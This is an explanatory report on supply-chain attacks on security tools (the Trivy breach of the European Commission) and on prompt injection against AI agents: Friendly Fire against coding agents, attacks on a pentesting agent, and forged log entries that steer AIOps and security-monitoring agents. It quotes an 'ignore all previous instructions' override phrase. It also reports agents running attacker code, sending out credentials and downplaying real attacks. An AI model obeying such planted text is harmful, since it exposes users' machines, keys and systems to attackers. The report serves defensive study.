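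Attackers tampered with another security scanner, KICS, in the same week, and then with a Python package from the communications company Telnyx. Researchers attribute the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP, whose name appears in the malware. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) quotes an executive at the security firm Mandiant who knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud environments. That number covers the whole campaign, and it is unclear how many of those victims were using Trivy. In August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they believe to be members of the group (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). The men face 14 charges between them (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*).

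### How the attack reached the European Commission

The best-documented victim is the European Commission, the European Union's executive branch. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, published an account of the breach with the Commission's agreement.

The Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. On March 19, the day of the malicious releases, an attacker obtained a secret key to the Commission's account with Amazon Web Services, which hosts the Commission's public websites. The key also gave management rights over other Commission accounts. That day the attacker searched for more secrets with TruffleHog, a tool defenders commonly use to find passwords left in code by mistake. The attacker then created a second key, attached it to an existing user to avoid notice, and began exploring.

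The Commission's security center received its first alerts on March 24, five days after the theft. They warned of possible misuse of Amazon's services, a possible account takeover and unusually heavy network traffic. The Commission shut off the attacker's access and informed CERT-EU the next day. By then the attacker had copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed. On March 28 an extortion group called ShinyHunters published it. It is unknown whether ShinyHunters also took part in the break-in, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

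The data came from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 of them inside the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and almost 52,000 files connected with outgoing email. Most of those files were automatic notifications with little content, but some may contain messages from members of the public. The websites stayed online, and investigators found no sign that the attacker had moved into the Commission's other accounts.

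CERT-EU has high confidence that the attacker got in through Trivy. The dates match, the attacker went after the kind of credentials the malware collected, and the Commission was running a compromised version at the time. This evidence is circumstantial, but no other explanation fits it as well.

Defensive automation therefore both let the attacker in and exposed the attack. Detection took five days, which was too slow to save the data, and copying was probably already under way when the traffic alert fired. Without the alerts, though, the attacker would have kept a key with management rights for longer, perhaps until ShinyHunters published the files.

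CERT-EU advises organizations to give build pipelines only the cloud permissions they need and to restrict the pipelines' access to stored credentials. It also recommends continued vulnerability scanning and more monitoring, with real-time alerts when a pipeline reads an unexpected secret or contacts an unknown address. Restricting access is compatible with more monitoring if the monitor itself has few privileges. A program that only reads Amazon's activity logs can raise an alarm but cannot change anything, whereas one that runs inside the pipeline beside the publishing keys would recreate the problem with Trivy.

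Datadog's experience with hackerbot-claw suggests that limited privileges matter more than fast alerts. An AI reviewer alerted Datadog's staff about half a minute after the first malicious proposal arrived, but the attacker's command had already run and failed 16 seconds earlier. The attacker tried again 18 minutes later and managed to run code. Hamsen and colleagues found that the attacker made only a harmless addition to a side branch, because company-wide rules protected the main code and the workflow held no important secrets. At Aqua, a similar mistake had exposed a token with access to much of the organization.

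The break-even calculation gives the same result. A scanner that cannot reach the keys finds just as many flaws but can do less damage if compromised, so an organization can tolerate a higher chance of compromise.

### Automatic updates or pinned versions

Pinning a piece of software means specifying the exact version to use. The most reliable way is to specify its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, because any change to the contents changes the hash. A tag is less reliable because whoever controls the project can usually point it at different code.

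Pinning protected many users in March. Pipelines that fetched Trivy's add-ons by the hash of a recent, safe version were not affected, and neither was LiteLLM's official Docker image, which used pinned components. Aqua's commercial products use a separate copy of Trivy that the company deliberately keeps behind the free version, and Aqua reports no sign that the malicious code reached them.

Pinning did not always protect users, however. Before April 2025, Trivy's main add-on fetched the second add-on by tag, so a user who had pinned an older version of the first could still receive malicious code through the second. The attacker also presented one of the changes that poisoned the Trivy release as a correction to a pinned version, which looks like good practice, but the hash in it pointed to malicious code. A hash guarantees that the contents stay the same, but the user still has to know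 that they were safe to begin with.

The larger drawback of pinning is that fixes no longer arrive automatically. A middle course is to keep upgrading but wait some days before adopting each new version, so that others have time to find problems. LiteLLM plans to do this. The table shows how this delay would have worked against the malicious versions, using the times each project's maintainers gave.

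| Malicious software | Available for | Would waiting a week to adopt new versions have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Trivy's main GitHub add-on | About 12 hours | No, the attacker altered existing versions |
| Trivy's installation add-on | About 4 hours | No, for the same reason |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | About 10 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About 40 minutes | Yes |

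Docker reports a longer period of risk for users who pulled the "latest" Trivy image. The attacker redirected that tag again after Aqua's first cleanup, so these users may have received malicious code at any time until early on March 23. Pinning by hash works best when combined with waiting before installing new versions, because the hash stops old versions from changing and the wait protects against bad new ones.

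Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the software does. Suppose attackers slip a malicious release into a tool once every five years, and the tool needs one urgent security fix a year. A one-week wait prevents 0.2 compromises a year if someone always finds the malicious release within the week and the user would otherwise have installed it. It also delays the urgent fix by seven days. The wait does more harm than good if an unpatched user has more than about a 2.9% daily chance of being compromised through the flaw.

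A scanner inside a build pipeline is probably well below that level, because outsiders cannot usually connect to it. Trivy keeps its list of known flaws in a separate database, so a pinned copy can still detect new ones. Data updates can cause harm too, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. A device that faces the open internet may be well above 2.9% once attackers know about a flaw, and automatic updates are usually the better choice there.

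The benefit of waiting to install a new release also depends on other people installing it sooner or someone inspecting it. BoostSecurity's automated monitoring flagged the strange behavior of Aqua's service account on March 19 as it was happening. If every user waited a week and no one did this kind of checking, a malicious release would take effect a week later.

### What counts of flaws can and cannot show

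One incident is weak evidence about security products in general, but several organizations count how often attackers exploit flaws in them. In *Hello 0-Days, My Old Friend* (2025), Google's threat intelligence group counted 75 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2024 before a fix was available. Of these, 33 were in business products, including 20 in security and networking products. In its review of 2025, published in March 2026, the group counted about 90 such flaws, nearly half in business products.

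Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 22% of breaches that began with an exploited flaw involved devices at the edge of a network, up from 3% the year before. These devices include virtual private network (VPN) gateways, which let staff connect from outside. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws during the year, and half of those fixes took longer than 32 days. For these products, slow updating looks like a much bigger problem than malicious updates.

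An older study measured harm from security products that were working as designed. Many antivirus programs and corporate network filters inspect encrypted web traffic by decrypting each connection, checking the contents and encrypting them again. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found a way for websites to detect this. Each browser opens an encrypted connection in a characteristic way, so a connection labeled as coming from Firefox but opened differently has probably passed through such a product.

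The study tested connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and the delivery network Cloudflare, and found that products had intercepted between 4% and 11% of them. Interception weakened 97% of the affected connections to Firefox's servers, 54% at Cloudflare and 32% at the shopping sites. It sometimes improved security for people with old browsers, because the product's encryption was better than the browser's. In laboratory tests, 11 of 12 corporate filters exposed connections to known attacks under their default settings, and 18 of 20 products for individual computers reduced security. Encryption standards and many of these products have changed since then, so the figures don't describe what is on sale in 2026. The study is still clear evidence that a whole class of defenses can weaken connections that were more secure without them.

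None of these figures shows whether the products did more harm than good. They help estimate *q*, the chance in the break-even calculation that a compromise comes through the defense, but only in part. A count of flaws does not include how many devices were in use or how many organizations attackers entered through each flaw, and it depends on where investigators look. The categories are also rough, since "security and networking" includes equipment whose main job is to carry traffic. Even Trivy is hard to classify. It has an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, but Docker points out that the attacker published with stolen credentials and did not exploit a bug in Trivy's code.

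The counts don't measure *r*, the share of attacks that the products stopped. Durumeric and colleagues measured weaker encryption, but not how much malware the same products caught by inspecting traffic, or how many attackers exploited the weakness. An estimate of net benefit would need similar organizations with and without a given product, and a record of every compromise in both groups. Even then, removing a product rarely removes the need for it. A company that disconnects its VPN gateway still has to let staff connect from home, and attackers will try whatever it installs instead.

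## AI agents that run the code they are asked to check

Attackers can turn an AI agent against its user without first taking over its release system, as they had to do with Trivy. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, published *Friendly Fire*, an attack on two popular coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When a user asked either agent to look for security problems in a booby-trapped software library, the agent ran the attacker's program on the user's machine.

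### How text becomes a command

A conventional scanner compares untrusted code, which an attacker may have written, with fixed rules, so the attacker generally needs a bug in the scanner to take it over. A language model reviewing the same code also has to interpret the comments and documentation to do its job, so an attacker can try to steer it with ordinary sentences.

This works because a model receives everything as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever files the agent has opened. Labels mark where each part begins, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the problem to attention, the operation a model uses to combine information from different tokens:

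Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers stored in the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. The model compares a token's query with every key to get scores, divides them by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, and uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values. The tokens of a sentence in a stranger's file get high weights if their keys match the query well, and the formula has no separate term for who wrote the sentence.

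AI models have no built-in barrier between data and instructions, but training can teach them to ignore commands in text labeled as outside material. Newer models do this much better than older ones. Still, training only makes a model less likely to obey such commands, and attackers can search for wording that works.

Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation, because people use them to interpret the contents.

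### The Friendly Fire experiment

Milanov and Khlaaf used standard installations of both agents on Linux, without add-ons. They ran Claude Code in "auto mode" and Codex in "auto-review." In both modes, a classifier approves commands in place of the user. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a free library for looking up map coordinates, and added a program that stood in for malware, along with files that made it look legitimate. A note in the project's documentation described running the program as a routine security check. The user typed only a one-sentence request for security testing. The agent read the note, assessed the program as safe and ran it without asking.

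Nothing in geopy's own code used the planted program, so it would not have harmed someone who only installed the library; the security review created the danger. Earlier attacks on coding agents had often used configuration files, and Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it applies those, but ordinary documentation doesn't trigger that question.

Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack against Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models, including Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had reported to be more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files did not belong to geopy, and Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both ran the program anyway. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither model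 found any. If a company uses one vendor's agent to double-check another's, the same text could therefore compromise both, which would be a common-mode failure.

Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but did not publish how many times they tried it or how often it worked. They warn that results vary from run to run and may change when the vendors update their systems. They stopped once the program had run, without trying to gain more privileges, spread to other machines or escape from a sandbox. The Hacker News (2026) reported that commands in the tested setup ran directly on the host machine with no sandbox, and it knew of no real attacks using the method.

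The agents' defenses do stop some injections. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programs, added text telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the injection, but other agents did not. An explicit order to delete files is easy to recognize as an attack, whereas Friendly Fire resembled the advice that many legitimate projects give contributors.

The worst place for such an attack may be a build pipeline like the ones that ran Trivy. Some pipelines install new versions of outside libraries automatically, and after the Trivy attack, having an AI agent inspect each version first would seem sensible. But if the agent can run commands in the same environment as the publishing keys, a poisoned update could steal the keys during the inspection.

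### Hijacking an agent through the system it tests

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had demonstrated a related attack a year earlier on CAI, an AI tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. CAI sends requests to the target and reads the replies, so whoever controls the target can put instructions in the replies. A harmful command does not stand out because CAI runs attack commands as part of its normal work.

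The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. They then added new defenses, including filters that look for suspicious patterns in replies and commands. With these in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay.

That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested the filters on the attacks they had already studied. CAI also had earlier safeguards, and each attack variant initially got past them. One safeguard labeled the target's replies as data, but the researchers report that the model took the label as a sign that the contents were trustworthy. They call their own defenses fragile and expect new model capabilities to open ways around them.

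A pattern filter would also have had less to detect in Friendly Fire, because the geopy note only recommended a security check. The text planted for CAI told the agent to run a command, often in a disguised form.

### Results for newer models

The models in the Friendly Fire study are no longer the newest. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5 and, on November 9, Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. In the vendors' own tests, newer models are clearly harder to attack. On coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

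In OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An agent that reviews code faces the indirect kind. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The earlier GPT-5.6 showed a similar gap, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

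Opus 5 has the widest range of published results. Two of them, reported by The Decoder, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi), describes that test and reports his own attack. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026), another independent researcher, veganmosfet, tried a different attack. The security company PromptArmor included Opus 5 in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that hides attacks in long office tasks.

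| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios in auto mode, ten tries each | 0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | 10.0% |
| veganmosfet, one attack in auto mode | 6 of 10 |
| Rehberger, one attack in auto mode | 60% to 80% in small samples |

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The first four tests average over many attacks, most of which fail. Rehberger and veganmosfet each built an attack for this product, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. The averages are a better guide to the risk from attacks sent out in bulk, while the two individual results are a better guide to the risk from a skilled attacker who has chosen a target.

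Attacks may sometimes succeed even though none did in Trajectory Labs' 720 trials. If the trials were all independent, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But repeated trials of the same scenario may tend to end the same way, in which case the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials and can rule out only rates above about 4%. Neither limit covers kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios left out.

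In Rehberger's attack, the user asked Claude only to summarize a website. Claude refused to run a program the site supplied and wrote its own replacement, but the way it ran the replacement still set off the attacker's code. Willison (2026) notes that in a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command. Chua and colleagues would call this disruption, because one safeguard prevented another from working.

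Other current models did about as well as Opus 5 or better on PromptArmor's benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. They succeeded in 33.3% of cases against the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.4% against Grok 4.5, so the choice of model matters a lot. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Its benchmark also uses office tasks, which may not predict how the models would handle a code review.

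### Can better models fix the flaw?

Milanov and Khlaaf say no model update can fix the flaw, because prompt injection follows from the way language models work. The AI Now Institute advises organizations not to use AI agents in cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure. In particular, it recommends against giving an agent untrusted data if the agent can run code or reach sensitive systems, or if people use its output for safety-critical decisions. Milanov and Khlaaf reject human approval of each command as a solution, partly because people stop paying attention after many requests. They also criticize programs that promote AI agents for defense, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

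Few people dispute that current models are vulnerable. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic holds in *How we contain Claude across products* that defenses in the model will never be completely effective. The failure of four models against one attack does not prove that every future model will fail. Someone may yet design a model that tracks where its text came from, but organizations have to choose among the models that exist now.

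People disagree about whether a model that attackers can hijack is still safe to use. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that training cannot remove the weakness, but he does not think this rules out using AI for defense. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. On this view, the remedy is to separate those powers.

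Friendly Fire fell outside both vendors' programs for reporting security flaws, and neither company had replied to a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic responded to Rehberger's later report by describing auto mode as a convenience with a best-effort classifier and saying that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of network traffic. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as Penligent summarizes it, also aims to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds.

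Both companies therefore accept much of the study's diagnosis, but not its advice to keep agents out of defense. Anthropic's position would be more convincing if its default settings matched it. Auto mode was optional when Milanov and Khlaaf tested it, but according to Rehberger, Claude Code has started in that mode by default since mid-August. Someone who accepts the defaults may never set up the isolation that Anthropic regards as the real protection.

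Vendors can still block particular attacks. Researchers presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August, and all three companies released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. These mitigations reduce the number of easy attacks, even if the general weakness remains.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The most direct remedy is to run the review in a sandbox that contains no passwords or keys and has no internet connection. A hijacked agent would still run the attacker's program, but the program would find little to steal and have nowhere to send it. Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings already block most of the attack, because they cut off the network and prevent programs from changing files outside the project. This is plausible, but Vaughan reasons from the documented settings and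 reports no test.

A sandbox is weaker if the agent can request exceptions. In Codex's auto-review mode, the classifier can approve commands that request wider sandbox permissions, so text that fools the classifier may also loosen the sandbox's restrictions. Anthropic describes a similar weakness in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides which commands must run inside it. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and nothing in that design could grant an exception.

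Milanov and Khlaaf object that sandboxes have bugs too, and cite two flaws found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. But an attacker would still have to both fool the agent and escape the sandbox. If a team has an agent review 500 outside packages a year, and one package in 10,000 contains an attack aimed at such agents, the team has about a 5% chance of encountering one each year. If the attack works 60% of the time, the review adds a yearly risk of about 3%. Switching to a model that falls for 10% of attacks lowers this to 0.5%. Keeping the weaker model but running it in a sandbox that 1% of successful attacks can escape lowers it to 0.03%.

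The earlier break-even example allowed an added risk of up to 5.3%, or about 0.5% for compromises that do ten times the damage. Without a sandbox, the weaker model's added risk is below the first limit but above the second, and the better model's is close to the second. With the sandbox, the weaker model's added risk is well below both. These inputs are invented, and the escape rate could be much higher if the attacker already knows of a flaw in the sandbox. The calculation also ignores any harm the program could do inside the sandbox.

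Anthropic's experience supports relying on the sandbox more than the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. The instructions came from the user, so the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect, but a sandbox that withheld the credentials or blocked outside connections would have stopped the theft.

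A sandbox also has to allow some connections, which attackers can misuse. Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own access token.

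Isolation can also hide the agent from other defenses. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their endpoint protection software, the kind of product CrowdStrike sells, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export the agent's logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company may have to give up some monitoring to isolate the agent more strongly.

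Another remedy is read-only review, in which the agent can open files but cannot run or change anything. Friendly Fire would then fail at its last step. The review would be less thorough, however, since running a program is often the best way to confirm a suspected flaw. A hijacked agent could also still report that a malicious library is clean, which is one reason the AI Now Institute warns against using an agent's output for critical decisions. Read-only review therefore stops fewer attacks but adds almost no risk of its own, and it does net harm mainly if people relax other checks because of it.

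Fixed rules can also limit an agent that is allowed to run commands. Vaughan suggests a short program that rejects any attempt to run a script from the project under review. Planted text cannot change the program's decision, and the program would probably have stopped Friendly Fire. But it would probably have missed Rehberger's attack, in which Claude ran code it had written itself.

A more ambitious design uses separate agents to read files and run commands. The first agent reads the untrusted files but has no tools, and passes on only structured facts, such as a file name, a line number and a type of flaw chosen from a fixed list. The second agent, which can run commands, sees those facts but never the original text. An attacker who hijacks the first agent can still make it report false facts, but has very little room to pass on a command. The drawback is that the second agent cannot act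 on anything the fixed format leaves out. If developers add a free-text field for convenience, injected instructions can reach the second agent again. Anthropic warns that these instructions may then be more dangerous than they were in the original file, because the second agent may give more trust to text from another agent in the same system.

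## AI agents that act on forged logs

A coding agent reads hostile text when someone gives it an untrusted project. Agents that keep websites running or watch them for break-ins read text from strangers all day, because any visitor can add lines to a website's logs. In one set of experiments, forged log entries led such agents to choose a harmful repair about 90% of the time, without the attacker having to break into anything first.

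### From alert to repair

A large online service may consist of dozens of programs running on many machines. Their telemetry comes in three main forms. Logs record single events, such as a failed login. Metrics track quantities such as memory use over time. Traces follow one request from program to program. Many companies now sell AI agents that read this telemetry and deal with faults. They market these agents as AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations."

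The work usually starts with an alert, which might go off when a site returns more than 100 errors in a minute. The agent searches the telemetry from around that time, checks the state of the machines, and runs more searches based on what it finds. Once it has a diagnosis, it proposes a repair, such as restarting a program, undoing a recent update or changing a setting. Depending on the company, either an engineer or the agent then carries out the repair. Security teams use similar agents to sort alerts, summarize incidents and recommend a response.

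The more these agents can do, the weaker the evidence that they are safe. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read telemetry and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change the systems they look after. It recommends that each new capability come with checks the agent cannot bypass, such as trying a change on a few machines first and keeping a way to reverse it.

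Outsiders can write part of the telemetry because a useful error record includes whatever caused the error. If a visitor asks for a page that doesn't exist, the web server records the address they typed. It may also record the name of their browser, which the visitor's software can set to any text. A record of a failed login often includes the username someone tried. Developers need these details to find bugs, so they can't simply stop recording them.

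Attackers have long forged log entries to hide intrusions or confuse investigators. Earlier researchers also misled automated defense systems by tampering with telemetry, but they assumed an attacker already inside the network. When a language model reads the logs, an outsider can plant an explanation or suggestion in them that the system may act on.

### False explanations for real errors

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested what an outsider could achieve with forged logs. Their attacker could use only the public parts of a website and did not know which agent or model managed it.

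The researchers' attack program explored the site and sent it many faulty requests. These caused real errors, which set off an alert. The requests also left notes in the logs for the agent to find. Each note gave a plausible but false reason for the errors and suggested a repair that would weaken the system. The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the note offers the agent an easy way to finish its task.

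The researchers tested the attack on three demonstration services from a standard benchmark, using two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. One repair installed software from a source the attacker controlled. Another replaced a program with an old version that had known flaws the attacker could exploit. The third weakened a security setting, for example by turning off encryption for some internal traffic. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

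| Condition | Trials in which the agent chose the attacker's repair |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking service | 82% |
| Agents using GPT-4o | 96% |
| Agents using GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Repair: return to an old, flawed version | 93% |
| Repair: install the attacker's software | 88% |
| Repair: weaken a security setting | 88% |

The hotel service was the hardest target because its telemetry recorded only the web addresses that visitors requested, and URL encoding garbled the notes. The paper lists 13 failures for it, which would make the attack's success rate 78% over 60 trials. Returning to an earlier version probably worked best because it is a normal response to a fault.

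A trial counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair, as judged by another language model. The researchers checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% includes repairs that an engineer might have rejected, although the bad advice might not have been easy to spot. The agents often added correct details of their own, such as the exact version of the web server, which made the false diagnosis look better researched than it was.

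When Pasquini and colleagues replaced their notes with ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, none worked. In just over half of those runs, the agent identified the log text as malicious. Friendly Fire succeeded against coding agents because its planted text, like the original notes, looked like ordinary advice about the task.

This also explains why prompt injection detectors helped little. The researchers tested three on their notes. Microsoft's and Meta's missed every note, and the third, DataSentinel, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry.

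An attacker doesn't always need to set off an alert, because some agents inspect a system on a schedule. In a test of scheduled inspection, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against the combination of agent and model that had resisted best.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4.1, the newer model, did better. Current models resist other kinds of indirect injection far more often, so 90% is probably too high for an agent built on one of them. But the published tests of those models mostly use coding, browsing and office tasks, in which the malicious instructions are unrelated to the user's request. These tests are weaker evidence of how an agent would handle a false diagnosis in a log, where it has to judge whether a technical claim is true. An attacker can also keep trying, because faulty requests take almost no effort to send.

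### Removing strangers' words from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defense, AIOpsShield, which relies on logs being much more regular than ordinary documents. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends the website faulty requests containing a harmless marker, then searches the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders can write. A language model then helps produce a template for each entry where the marker appears, separating the parts the system wrote from the parts a visitor supplied.

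Once the agent is running, the filter replaces the visitor's text with a neutral label. A forged username becomes something like "User#12" before it reaches the agent. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still trace forty errors to one user. Engineers can still read the original entries.

With the filter in place, none of the attacks succeeded, but the test favored the defense. AIOpsShield finds the places where outsiders can write by using the same exploration program as the attack, so the test left out any entry point that program misses, and a real attacker might find one. The researchers reply that defenders know their own system better than an outsider does and can list missed entry points by hand. That is a fair point for a company that does this work and repeats it whenever the website changes. The filter also does nothing about false information that arrives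 by another route, such as a compromised tool the agent uses.

The researchers tested the filter for side effects by giving an agent 12 repair tasks, each three times with the filter and three times without. It succeeded in 17 of 36 filtered runs and 18 of 36 unfiltered ones. That suggests little harm, but five of the tasks could not have revealed any, because the agent never solved them under either condition. All 12 tasks also came from two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, neither of which involves visitor input. The filter would hinder the agent more if unusual visitor input were crashing the program, since it would hide the most important clue.

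The evidence an agent needs is in a log field that outsiders control much more often in security work than in other work. For example, when someone tries to break into a database through a web form, they put the attack in the form, and the log records it in such a field. An agent that never sees the field can't be fooled by it, but may not recognize the attack.

### Attackers who vouch for themselves

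Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested what happens when a security agent does read those fields. They generated artificial logs of attacks and harmless traffic and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to label each event as harmful or harmless, summarize it, and recommend a response. They added text to every malicious log that was meant to make the attack look harmless.

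They used four styles of text. Entries that directly ordered the model to ignore its instructions had little effect, as did entries that imitated encoded data. Entries that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator, or that imitated the formatting at the end of a log and then added a verdict, worked much better. The table shows the strongest attack on labeling and the strongest on summaries, with 120 malicious logs in each test.

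| Defense | False authority, when labeling | Imitated formatting, when summarizing | Average of all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 27% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious words | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 33% | 38% | 12% |

The averages overstate the defenses' effectiveness because they include two attack styles that rarely worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. Restricting the model to fixed answers had the best average but was worse than marking alone against false claims of authority. The restriction limits what the model can write, but the model still reads the forged claim before choosing an answer.

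Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because a summary can mislead by leaving something out. In most of the successful cases, the model omitted the attack or described it in milder terms without calling the event harmless, so a check that looked only for a false "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of them. Recommendations were harder to corrupt. The best attack succeeded 39% of the time without defenses, but each time it did, the model advised doing nothing about a real attack.

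These rates describe one small, old model reading artificial logs, and they shouldn't be applied to current products. Pandey and Bhujang ran into a similar problem with a simulated analyst they built from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time when the model labeled logs without defenses, but the actual rate was zero. Newer models may likewise have learned to distrust forged notes from administrators, and attackers may have found something else that works.

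The researchers recommend making a model cite the specific evidence behind any "harmless" verdict and treating its output on serious alerts as advice. Software can easily check the cited evidence and reject a verdict that rests only on fields an outsider could have written.

### Why most alarms are false

Automatic response is risky even when nobody tampers with the logs. Suppose a monitoring system examines a million events, ten of which are attacks. It detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless events, which sounds excellent. On average it will flag 9.9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless events, so the share of alerts that are real is

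9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

There are about 100,000 harmless events for every attack, so even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than real ones. Detecting more of the attacks barely helps, so it is much more useful to reduce false alarms, even if that means missing some attacks.

| Attacks detected | False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
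|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Whether a machine should act on such alerts depends on how much harm a mistaken response does. In the first row, an automatic response acts wrongly about 101 times for each attack it stops, so it does more good than harm only if stopping an attack prevents more than 101 times the harm of one mistaken response. That is easily true of asking someone to log in again, but probably not of disconnecting a hospital's records server.

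Real systems can do better than this calculation suggests, because an attack usually leaves several traces and software can group related events before raising an alert. But they can also do worse, because attackers can trigger alerts deliberately, as Pasquini and colleagues did with a burst of faulty requests. If the automatic response is to shut down the affected service, an attacker can use the defense to take the service offline.

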